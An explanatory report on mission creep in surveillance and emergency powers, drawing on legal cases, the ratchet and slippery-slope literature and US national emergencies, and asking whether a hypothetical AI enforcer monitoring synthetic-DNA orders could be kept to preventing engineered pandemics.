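# Mission creep in security powers, and whether an AI enforcer could be kept to existential threats

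## What is mission creep, and what would an AI enforcer be?

Mission creep is the widening of an organization's mandate beyond the purpose that justified it. In February 2008, officials of Poole Borough Council, in the south of England, used a law on covert surveillance to watch a couple and their three young children for three weeks. The officials wanted to check whether the family really lived in the catchment area of a popular school.

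The law was the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which allows secret surveillance only where it is necessary on a listed ground and proportionate to the aim. On the official form, the council gave national security and the prevention of crime or disorder as its grounds. An education officer then drove past the family's two properties every day, and once followed the mother's car along ten roads to a school. In *Paton v Poole Borough Council* (2010), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled against the council. It held that the council's purpose had been to check an address, not to detect crime. By then the council had concluded, on balance, that the family did live in the catchment area on the relevant date, and had given the child the place. Its cabinet had also agreed, well before the ruling, to stop using surveillance in school admissions.

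A mandate here means the purpose of a body's power and the limits on that power. It can widen in law, when someone rewrites the text, or in practice, when officials apply the existing text more broadly, as in Poole.

"Mission creep" was originally a military term. Merriam-Webster dates it to 1991, and newspapers took it up in 1993, when a relief operation in Somalia turned into a hunt for a militia leader. In *The Problem of Mission Creep*, Kvernbekk, Bøe-Hansen and colleagues (2020) describe an unintended and almost inexorable tendency of military actions to outgrow their original scope. Their major example is Afghanistan, where a campaign against al-Qaeda's strongholds in 2001 had by 2008 become a project to build a stable and prosperous democracy. Lawyers borrowed the term, and *Mission Creep in National Security Law* (Baldwin and Koslosky, 2012) uses it to mean applying anti-terrorism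 law to ordinary offences and to other activities that legislators did not have in mind. *Control Creep* (Innes, 2001) uses the looser term "control creep" for the spread of policing and surveillance as a whole into new areas of life. That may well be happening too, but it is hard to test. It is easier to check from the record whether one body has kept to one mandate.

Function creep is the same process in a database or technical system, which comes to be used for purposes it wasn't set up to serve. *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay by Kornweitz for the AI Now Institute, gives the example of a system that controls which workers may enter a company's grounds and ends up tracking attendance or detecting who is wearing a face mask.

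Hundreds of publications a year criticise function creep, but nobody had analysed the concept until the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops did in *The concept of function creep* (2021). He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

The change is "imperceptibly" "transformative" because it is a change of kind that looks like a change of degree. The company gate already logs each worker's arrival, so an attendance report is just one more printout, and nobody discusses it. Yet the company is now using an entry system to supervise its workers. On Koops's account, this is also how creep differs from innovation. Plenty of systems gain new functions without anyone calling it creep. The word applies when people have not acknowledged the new function as a real change that calls for discussion.

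The change is "contestable" because people did not recognise it for what it was when it happened, so they have yet to argue about whether it is justified. The operators may have good reasons for it. According to Kornweitz, Koops proposes regular review, in which the people who run a system explain why a new use fits the system's purpose and, where necessary, take steps to make it more acceptable. European data protection law goes further with purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another that is incompatible with it. Kornweitz points out that police and intelligence agencies, where the rule is most needed, have broad mandates that let them override it in the name of national security.

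The military and technical definitions differ on intent. Kvernbekk and colleagues define creep as unintended. That doesn't quite fit security powers, because the officials in Poole intended to watch the family and had taken advice from a colleague who specialised in education law. But nobody had openly decided that covert surveillance should be available for school admissions. A better test is whether the expansion was acknowledged, and this works for agencies as well as databases.

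### Creep and open extension

If a parliament debates whether a power created to fight terrorism should also cover kidnapping, and votes that it should, that is an extension rather than mission creep, even if the decision is foolish. Somebody proposed the new purpose and gave reasons for it, and voters can punish the people who agreed.

Siegel (2000), in *Mission Creep or Mission Misunderstood?*, drew much the same line for military operations, and found that the single phrase was covering four different things:

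- Task accretion: troops take on extra jobs to reach an unchanged goal. In 1991 US Marines and other forces restored basic utilities in northern Iraq so that Kurdish refugees would return to the cities.
- Mission leap: leaders explicitly choose a radically different mission. Emergency relief for those same refugees became, within days, a coalition mission to take them home and protect them there.
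- Mission shift: people on the spot take on tasks that drag the goal along behind them. In 1993 a French general flew to besieged Srebrenica and publicly denounced the Serbian attacks, which created pressure for the United Nations to declare safe havens.
- Mission transition: leaders let the goal drift without saying so, perhaps without noticing.

Siegel regards task accretion and mission leap as inevitable, since nobody can foresee everything before an operation starts. The serious problems come with mission shift and mission transition, when the forces' actions no longer match any purpose that someone has set for them. But Siegel calls mission leaps explicit choices "whether or not political or military leaders recognize their implications", and a legislature can likewise vote openly for something it has not understood.

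One British case is borderline, but it is closer to a power drafted too broadly at the start than to mission creep. On 8 October 2008, as Iceland's banks were failing, the government froze funds connected with one of them under HM Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008), which took effect ten minutes after the Treasury made it. The order rested on the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament had passed three months after the September 11 attacks. Lib Dem Voice's *First they came for the Icelanders*, a post on a party blog, points out that the part of the Act on freezing orders does not mention terrorism. It requires only that foreign persons or governments have harmed the British economy or are likely to, so the Treasury stayed within its mandate as written. Members of Parliament in 2001 may not have understood that they were creating a power over failing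 banks, however, and careful drafting can allow a government to claim later that a power was always meant to be this wide.

A mandate can also expand without new text or new powers, because people redescribe the problem. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (2026) discusses a paper that finds American policymakers recasting misinformation, antitrust, sex trafficking and children's use of social media as cybersecurity issues. Once relabelled, these important but not existential problems qualify for emergency politics and law. Any body whose mandate depends on the word "existential" would have to account for this kind of relabelling.

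Accusations of mission creep deserve some suspicion. Siegel quotes Richard Holbrooke, who negotiated the 1995 Dayton Accords that ended the war in Bosnia, as complaining that the US military never defined "mission creep" and invoked it "only to kill someone else's proposal". To establish that a mandate has widened, a critic has to go beyond the label and say what widened, and how far it extended before and after.

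### Six ways a mandate can widen

A security power has a purpose, targets, a trigger, a duration, users and tools, and any of these can expand while the others stay the same.

- Purpose, or what the power is for. Disease reports that health authorities gathered to investigate outbreaks came to serve research, budgeting and policy planning, a shift that Mariner (2007), in *Mission Creep*, examines for its legal risks.
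- Targets, or whom the power reaches. In Poole the council put three children aged between 3 and 10 under surveillance, though nobody suspected them of anything.
- Threshold for action, or how serious and how well supported a suspicion must be. The form that authorised the Poole operation named no specific crime.
- Duration, or how long the power lasts. The relief effort for Kurdish refugees in 1991 began as a short-lived emergency programme, and allied aircraft were still enforcing a no-fly zone in 1998.
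- Who may use the power. Police forces may gain access to records that an immigration service collected, as Kornweitz notes.
- Means, or what the body may do. In Somalia a mission that had started by protecting food deliveries went on to mount armed raids.

This report uses these six dimensions to assess the later cases, from emergency powers to nuclear inspection. A power often changes on several at once (the Somali raids served a new purpose as well as using new means), but it can also shrink on one while it grows on another. When Poole's cabinet ended the use of surveillance in school admissions, for example, it narrowed the purposes for which the council would use a power it still held.

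### The AI enforcer

An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. An AI enforcer is a hypothetical AI system with authority to detect and stop activities that threaten catastrophe. The idea comes from writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubt that ordinary states can stop every catastrophic use of technology.

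A police force that stopped 99% of burglaries would be very successful, but the same rate could be too low for existential threats. Suppose that over some decades a hundred groups try to release a pathogen capable of ending civilisation, and the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Proponents of an AI enforcer argue that only something that watches far more closely and reacts far faster than human agencies could lower that figure. The hundred attempts are hypothetical, and the argument is much weaker if the true number is two, which would put the chance at about 2%.

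An enforcer of this kind would hold two powers, to watch and to stop, and each can creep beyond its original purpose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for tracing AI agents in China, covers both powers on a smaller scale. It uses "function creep" for the drift from tracing an agent on judicial authority to routine administrative surveillance. It proposes the same safeguards for its "kill switch", the power to revoke someone's agents: who orders it, by what process, and with what appeal and public reporting. Those are questions for the controllers, meaning the people or institutions that can instruct, amend or shut down the system.

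Kornweitz objects that face recognition and similar systems are built to be repurposed, so creep is how they normally work, and it is misleading to treat each new use as an accident that happened to a well-defined tool. This objection applies more strongly to an AI enforcer than to the company gate, because an AI able to judge whether a laboratory is preparing a pandemic would surely be able to judge many other things about that laboratory. I think Koops's definition survives the objection, since it depends on a system's "proper activity", what it is supposed to do, and not on what it can do. But the objection does mean that an AI enforcer's limits could not be inferred from its abilities, and someone would have to impose them.

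Mission creep can also do harm when it is only suspected. When the World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of aid recipients, announced a partnership with the data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to those records, but Kornweitz argues that suspicion alone put the workers in danger.

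As a running example, suppose a group of states signs a treaty and sets up a body to run an AI that monitors orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment worldwide. Companies make synthetic DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company posts back the molecule. Most customers are doing ordinary biology, but someone could order the parts of a dangerous virus. The AI can halt an order or close a laboratory, but it is allowed to do so only to prevent engineered pandemics.

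| What can widen | The DNA-synthesis enforcer's mandate | A widened version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing engineered pandemics | Catching drug makers or patent infringers |
| Targets | Buyers of synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment | Anyone who works or corresponds with them |
| Threshold | Evidence that an order could help to build a pandemic pathogen | Any order that the system cannot explain |
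| Duration | While engineered pandemics remain a danger | Indefinitely, even after better defences remove the danger |
| Who may use it | The treaty body | National police forces that request searches |
| Means | Halting orders, closing laboratories | Freezing bank accounts, blocking travel |

Even the left-hand version is slightly wider than "existential threats only", because most engineered pandemics would not end humanity. Few people would want the enforcer to allow one that killed ten million people. So nearly everybody would take the first step past the strict limit before the system was switched on.

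The later steps would be tempting for more ordinary reasons. To find the rare dangerous order, the AI has to read all the harmless ones too. These will include a chemist's plan for yeast that brews opioids, a start-up's copy of a gene that a competitor has patented, and the purchases of a laboratory whose director has annoyed a member government. The enforcer would already have the information and the power to act on these orders, so something would have to keep it from policing drugs, patents or dissent.

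## Why do powers built for extreme threats spread?

The best-known answer comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in emergencies and never shrinks all the way back. He called this the ratchet effect. His main cases were the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each, according to a summary on the economics website Econlib, the US federal government raised taxes, started spending programmes and took on more regulatory power. It gave up much of the new power after each crisis but kept some, so the next expansion started from a higher level.

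In a crisis, people believe the government must act at once, so legislators pass measures quickly and call them temporary. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* argues that such formal changes tend to last for years or decades, even when Congress and the president made them hastily. By the time the danger has passed, offices, staff and routines depend on the new powers.

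Emergencies also change the people who serve in them. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), Higgs complained that other economists kept testing the ratchet effect by looking for a lasting jump in government spending, when he thought the more important legacies were institutional and ideological. His example is the circle around Henry Stimson, US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Stimson's biographer Godfrey Hodgson wrote that wartime service gave a generation of educated Americans "a taste for power, as opposed to business success". They took that taste and their wartime contacts back to their law offices and classrooms, and in Higgs's view they influenced American foreign and defence policy for decades.

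Whether the federal government has grown depends on the measure. The Independent Institute puts federal employment at 1.9 million in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024. The American population more than doubled in that time, so the federal workforce shrank relative to the country. But Higgs, as quoted in *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of the book, holds that the essence of government is "coercive power" and that its size is a poor guide to this. That is reasonable, since a government with computers can watch more people with fewer clerks. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because there are few figures for attitudes and contacts, and a determined historian can find examples of them in almost any period.

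The ratchet mostly explains why powers last. A power could last for a century and still serve only its original purpose, so the spread to new purposes needs a further explanation.

### When the first step makes the second cheaper

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh offers several explanations. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later bring about decision B, which you oppose. A sensible line between A and B helps only if other voters, judges and legislators will choose to draw it there.

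Volokh's main example is a proposal to put police cameras on street lamps. Decision A is to install the cameras but soon wipe the tapes. Decision B adds face recognition and permanent archives. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want A but not B, and 60% want B but would accept A. Suppose also that 30% of the voters in the last two groups think cameras cost too much, so they vote against them at first.

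| What voters want | Share of voters | Vote for A at the start | Vote for B at the start | Vote for B once cameras are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A, but not B | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 42% | 60% |

A direct proposal for cameras with face recognition fails with 42% of the vote, but plain cameras pass with 56%. A few years later, somebody proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost. This removes the objection about money, and the proposal passes with 60%, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The voters who wanted only plain cameras preferred an outcome that was never going to last, and by voting for it they helped build a system they dislike.

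Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slope, and the cost need not be money. With a gun register, the police know where the guns are, which would make a later confiscation easier. The register may also make searches easier to justify legally. The US Constitution forbids searching every house in a town for guns, but a judge might accept an entry in the register as grounds for searching a particular house. Experience can also make expansion easier, since officials who have run a small programme know how to run a large one. Volokh notes that confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but concedes that nobody can be sure the registers helped to cause it.

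The DNA-synthesis enforcer could spread to other purposes because each additional use costs little. Suppose the treaty states spend $2 billion on a system that reads every order for synthetic DNA. A drugs agency could never have justified that sum to catch people who brew opioids with modified yeast. Once the system exists, the agency has to pay only for an extra search, perhaps a few thousand dollars in computing and staff time. Cost no longer keeps drug enforcement out of the DNA trade, even though nobody has decided that opioids threaten human survival.

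Kornweitz, who regards creep as the normal condition of algorithmic systems, would expect this. A model that recognises tents in satellite images can estimate the population of a refugee camp, and an army could presumably use the same model to find the camp. Kornweitz is sceptical even of building purpose limits into police software, so that it pauses at a doubtful use and waits for a human to decide. The pause can hurt people who need the processing, for instance to get their documents, and Kornweitz thinks the belief that design can control use is what lets creep happen. This argument convincingly explains how easily a flexible system can take on new work, but it explains less about who will ask for that work. And if every such system creeps by nature, something else must explain why some have crept much further than others.

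Other slippery slopes work by changing people's opinions. In Reason's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of a later serialisation of the 2003 article, Volokh describes an "is-ought heuristic" in which people infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound, then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. People used to the state checking DNA orders for weapons may see no objection to checking chemical orders as well. A first step can also change which option looks moderate. Before any gun ban, a ban on all handguns is the extreme proposal. Reason's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* points out that after a ban on small, cheap handguns, the total handgun ban is the middle option between the existing law and a ban on all firearms.

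Some campaigners count on one measure getting the public used to the next. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban, called the American ban on assault weapons purely symbolic, and Reason quotes him as saying its real justification was to "desensitize the public". Yet Volokh finds it less plausible that gun registration would lead to confiscation by changing opinions than by making confiscation cheaper and legally easier. The same is probably true of most security systems, because the public can hardly get used to a system it seldom hears about, while the officials who run it know exactly what one more search would cost.

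### Blame and elastic words

Even when a power is easy to put to new uses, officials still have to allow them, or at least not stop them. Austen Givens, in Harvard National Security Journal's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (2013), describes a politician's nightmare in which a legislator leads the repeal of an anti-terrorism law and terrorists attack within a week. The repeal may have made no difference, but voters will connect the two events because they happened so close together, and the legislator becomes the person who "turned off the alarm system". A legislator who leaves a useless power in place faces no comparable blame. The harm from overreach is spread in small amounts across many people, most of whom never find out. So a power can survive even when the officials responsible for it privately doubt that it works. Calling a threat "existential" would make this worse, since few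 politicians would want to be known for weakening the defence against human extinction.

Givens adds some more benign reasons. Anti-terrorism laws may last because they are effective, or because they help against several threats. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after al-Qaeda's attacks, also helps investigators pursue the Animal Liberation Front. Agencies also risk losing staff, money and political support if the old rules return. Givens lists all these as plausible causes and does not try to prove that a ratchet exists.

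How far these pressures can expand a power depends on the wording of its mandate. In the 1780s, when Americans were debating whether to ban standing armies in peacetime, Alexander Hamilton argued that a ban with an exception for danger would achieve nothing, because the government could keep its troops for as long as it supposed public safety to be "in any degree of jeopardy". Courts may do little to limit the expansion. Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, argues that judges in a crisis know they have little information about the threat and fear the consequences of saying no, so they tend to find "clear" authority in statutes that are far from clear.

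Security powers can spread even when legislators narrow them before passing them. After the September 11 attacks, the White House asked Congress for authority to use force against "any future acts of terrorism or aggression". *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) recounts that congressional leaders saw that "aggression" could cover so much that a president might never need to ask them for authority again. Within three days, they removed the broad grant and limited the authority to those responsible for the attacks and those who had harboured them. Later administrations still relied on the narrower text to fight groups that had no part in the attacks, including Islamic State.

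### Fifty quiet years

Most agencies want a larger budget, but one that guards against a very rare catastrophe also struggles to defend the budget it has. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year unless someone stops it, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of 50 quiet years in a row is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. The agency would therefore probably reach its fiftieth anniversary without having had a catastrophe to stop, and most of its staff would have spent their whole careers waiting for one.

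The body could still be an excellent investment. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance amounts to an average of eight million deaths a year, and preventing even half of those would justify an enormous budget. But the body can't demonstrate that it is preventing them. After 50 years, a body that would stop every catastrophe is certain to have a clean record, but one that would stop none has a 95% chance of the same record. A legislator who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the body works at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.951), or about 51%, which is one percentage point higher than at the start.

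The director has to face a budget committee every year. To have something to report, the director can lower the threshold for an alarm, so that more orders count as suspicious, or take on work with visible results. If the DNA-synthesis enforcer costs $500 million a year and helps the police close 300 drug laboratories, closing them may be worth only a fraction of the money, but it is the part of the work that the committee can see. There are also respectable arguments for the extra work. For example, a detector that has never detected anything may be broken, and regular use would reveal the fault. But the enforcer will then recruit people who are good at drug cases and promote those who close the most laboratories, and after twenty years drugs could be its main business.

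This pressure is strongest for the rarest threats. At a risk of 1 in 20 a year, the chance of 50 years without a case is only about 8%, so a body that deals with ordinary terrorism will usually have some real cases to cite. Existential threats are much rarer, which makes a mandate to prevent them unusually prone to this kind of creep, at least through the people who fund and direct the body. Whether a machine would itself look for work is a separate question. A committee that sees no catastrophes may instead cut the budget, leaving the body without the money to expand. Much depends on whether funders will pay for readiness and judge it by drills, as they would for a lifeboat station.

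### Is there really a ratchet?

All these mechanisms are plausible, but plausible mechanisms are easy to propose. The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, complain that the ratchet theory became a fixture of debate without rigorous analysis. Their main objection is that the theory has no mechanism that lets powers grow but stops them from shrinking. Slow legislatures and attachment to the status quo make a power hard to remove, but they should make it equally hard to introduce. The theory also assumes that people keep agreeing to emergency measures without foreseeing that the measures will stay. Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than recurrent emergencies do, and they point out that individual rights may have grown over time too.

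They have some historical support. During the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Critics feared that the country would lose the right for good. Lincoln replied that a man does not grow so fond of emetics, drugs that induce vomiting, during an illness that he keeps living on them once he is well. The right returned in full after the war, according to a text in the Gifford Lectures archive. In a later book, reviewed in the Washington Examiner's *Executive Action*, the same two professors argue more generally that emergencies fade and that the American system does not tolerate unconstrained power for long.

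The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006) observes that the measures after 2001 were mild compared with those in earlier wars. The US government interned more than 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War and did nothing on that scale after September 11. This is good evidence against a simple ratchet in detention, where each emergency starts from the last one's restrictions and adds harsher ones. It is weaker evidence about surveillance, much of which was still secret in 2006.

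Governments do not get everything they ask for, even at the height of an emergency. Vermeule examined three laws passed after the attacks of 2001 in the United States and 2005 in London, and found that each gave the executive substantially less than it had requested. The Bush administration wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without judicial review. Congress allowed seven days and added judicial review. Tony Blair's government lost a vote in the House of Commons on raising the limit for holding terrorism suspects from 14 days to 90. These cases show that legislators can resist the executive during a panic, though Vermeule accepts that executives usually do gain some power. Because the cases concern the size of the initial grant, they are little evidence of whether executives later give that power back.

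The sceptics seem to be wrong that the mechanism is missing, because Volokh's article contains one. In its hypothetical electorate, marijuana is legal and changing a law takes 55% of the vote. A strict ban gets 50% and fails, while a mildly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. The 20% of voters who would rather keep marijuana legal, but think that a law nobody enforces is worse than a strict one, then join the supporters of strict enforcement, which passes with 60%. A proposal to legalise marijuana again gets 50% and fails. The law has become stricter and stayed that way, although nobody panicked or changed their mind. This proves that a ratchet is possible, but not that it is common, and Volokh agrees that slippery slopes are unlikely where voters are fully rational and everyone prefers the middle position to the far extreme.

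Another objection is that powers do widen, but that this is not necessarily bad. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) argues that emergencies bring new information. Before September 11, airline security assumed that hijackers did not want to die and could not fly the plane. The attacks showed that both assumptions were false and that better security could save thousands of lives, not the hundreds planners had counted on, so it made sense to want more of it. Posner and Vermeule also credit emergencies with some of the best changes in American history, including the end of slavery and the creation of social security. It is not bad if a ratchet makes those changes hard to undo. New uses of data can be valuable too. Kornweitz describes how researchers used a system that scored patients' health risks for a purpose its designers had not intended, and found that it rated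 black patients as healthier than equally sick white ones.

Excessive fear of creep also does harm. Vermeule reads the *Federalist Papers*, the essays in which Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the US Constitution, as accepting that some abuse comes with any power worth having. Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which voters reject a measure that most of them would like because they fear the next one. For the same reason, a group of states could turn down an enforcer that would have prevented a pandemic. Volokh's remedy is a firm guarantee against the next step, such as a constitutional right, which makes the first step safer to accept.

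### What evidence would settle it

The learning argument is weaker when an emergency gives officials the chance to get a power they already wanted. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet, to whom Posner and Vermeule were replying, distinguished such emergencies, which merely loosen political constraints, from those that provide new information. Old drafts and rejected bills can help to tell the two apart. If a ministry had asked for the same power for years, it probably learned little about the threat from the emergency, although the public may have learned something.

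A more direct test is how often governments give emergency powers up. If there is a ratchet, most of these powers should outlive the danger, whereas the sceptics expect most to lapse or shrink once it recedes. The count has to include every power a government took, because a list of famous scandals will make creep look universal. It also needs a comparison with ordinary laws. If legislators hardly ever repeal anything, the survival of security powers shows inertia rather than an effect specific to emergencies. The timing of growth provides another test. If Posner and Vermeule are right about technology and population, power should grow steadily, in quiet decades as well as violent ones, whereas Higgs's theory predicts jumps at each crisis followed by partial falls.

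Persistence alone can't distinguish learning from creep, because a society would also keep a useful lesson. Telling them apart requires looking at how each new use began. An extension may well be learning if a legislature debated it openly with accurate information about what the system did. It is hard to describe a change as something society had learned if an agency reinterpreted an old text in private and the public found out from a leak. Declared emergencies are a good place to start counting, because governments usually have to announce when they begin and end.

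## Do emergency powers end with the emergency?

Emergency powers often end with the emergency. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) measures how long countries took to regain their earlier institutional quality and civil liberties after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly. In others, recovery took a very long time or may never have happened in practice, and it was slower where the constitution gives the executive more power during an emergency. These results don't fit a simple ratchet, in which every crisis leaves the state stronger. But the measures are broad, and a country could recover its old level of civil liberties while keeping a particular power it took in the emergency.

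Nine in ten constitutions have rules on who can declare a state of emergency and what powers follow. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in the *Introduction* to their book *State of Emergency* that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019. In May 2020, 99 countries were under one at the same time because of Covid-19.

### How often governments break their own rules

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, class an emergency as unlawful if the government broke the constitution's rules when declaring it, broke them while it lasted, or kept it going longer than the constitution allows. By this definition, 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) were unlawful.

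Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. The second finding is unsurprising, since a government that faces riots or a coup has opponents to use the powers against. Among 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events, the risk of an unlawful emergency was also higher during recessions and where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

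Surprisingly, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. The simplest explanation is that each extra requirement is another rule a government can break. If a constitution let the president declare an emergency alone, for any reason and any length of time, no emergency declared under it would be unlawful. So the 13% is a poor guide to how often governments misuse emergency powers, because a lawful emergency can last for decades.

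The contrast between autocracies and democracies is not stable either. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies.

### Do broad powers save lives?

The usual defence of broad emergency powers is that they help governments protect people. In *Emergencies* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this on natural disasters, which governments can't stage. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six features. Three determine how easy it is to declare an emergency, through rules on who can do it, who has to agree, and on what grounds. The other three cover what the executive gains, which is whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and seize property or censor the press.

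They then checked whether these scores predicted the number of people killed, after allowing for the number of people affected, population, income, type of government and other differences between countries. More people died where the executive gained more power, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall, but basic rights suffered more where declaring one was easy.

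Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to enhance their own power. If so, the harm should appear mainly where governments declared an emergency, since powers are unlikely to cause deaths unless they are invoked. But they found no significant difference between governments that declared an emergency and governments that didn't. The estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, so the pretext theory may still be right. However, constitutions seldom change, so the study mostly compares one country with another, and countries whose constitutions give the executive strong powers may be bad at disaster relief for other reasons, such as corruption. The safest conclusion is that the data show no sign that broad powers save lives.

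### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the chance of erosion were 2% in an ordinary year, it would be 3.5% in a year under an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without erosion. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on the method of analysis.

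Lührmann and Rooney explain their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They took 54 cases in which country experts judged that a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down, and compared them with records of declared emergencies, allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality. They write, accurately, that emergencies "coincide" with decline. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan of Turkey declared an emergency, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. The emergency made this crackdown easier, but the coup attempt helped to cause both, and a president with those aims might have found another way to achieve them. An emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline as well as something that makes it worse, and the title of the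 2019 version allows for this.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways terrorist attacks can lead to democratic decline. It tentatively gives more weight to the growth of the state and to populist politics than to emergency powers.

### Renewing an emergency 47 times

Studies of this kind can't show what happened to each power. The American record can, because presidents have to publish their declarations and renewals.

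In many countries the constitution itself gives the head of state emergency powers. In the United States they come mainly from Congress, as Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The powers themselves are scattered through other laws. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions one that waives rules on the disposal of garbage at sea.

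The original Act also let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs simple majorities in both houses but not the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress can override the executive only through a measure that goes to the president like any other bill. The president can therefore veto a resolution to end an emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to overrule the veto, a hurdle that Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls effectively insurmountable. A president can keep an emergency in force with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. In 2019 Congress voted to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed the resolution.

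Posner and Vermeule found that the ratchet theory lacked a one-way mechanism. American law has had something close to one since *Chadha*, because the president can declare an emergency alone, but Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end it over the president's objection. This mechanism works only while the president wants the emergency to continue. A successor can end it with a signature, as Joe Biden did with the border emergency on his first day in office, or let it expire after a year by not renewing it. The swine flu emergency of 2009 seems to have lapsed this way.

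More often, presidents renew emergencies. The oldest one still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, as Little (2025) recounts on the History Channel's website. The latest renewal is the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November. It gives as reasons that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that agreements from January 1981 are still being implemented.

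Few emergencies have lasted that long. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 89 that presidents declared between November 1979 and July 2025, of which about 45 were still in force in June 2026. The Preamble's title puts the number in force at 48. So roughly half have ended, some promptly. The emergency over Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks. The one over South Africa ended in 1991, as apartheid was collapsing, and Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that Biden signed. Presidents also ended emergencies over Nicaragua, Burma and the International Criminal Court, but later presidents declared new ones on the same subjects.

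Nearly all the emergencies still in force exist to support sanctions. To keep a Belarusian official's bank account frozen, for example, the US president has to renew the Belarus emergency every year, and presidents have done so since 2006. Calling this an emergency after twenty years is a legal fiction, but the power is still directed at people who undermine democracy in Belarus, so its duration has grown much more than its purpose. Routine renewal can also accompany wider use. Israel has been under a declared emergency since 1948, and Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how emergency mechanisms there have come to be used for issues unrelated to national security.

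### From frozen assets to tariffs

Most of the American emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It applies when the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then block property and "regulate" or "prohibit" imports, among other things.

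The early targets of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act were mostly governments, such as those of Iran, Nicaragua, South Africa and Libya. In 1995 Bill Clinton used it against terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process, and later that year against drug traffickers. Later presidents used it against hackers, people who interfere in American elections and, in 2020, the video app TikTok. Presidents used much the same measures throughout, freezing assets and banning transactions.

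The means changed too in 2025, when Trump became the first president to base tariffs on the Act. On 1 February he announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs. On 2 April he declared a new emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner. The Act requires an unusual and extraordinary threat, but his declaration called the deficits "large and persistent", which does not fit that description well.

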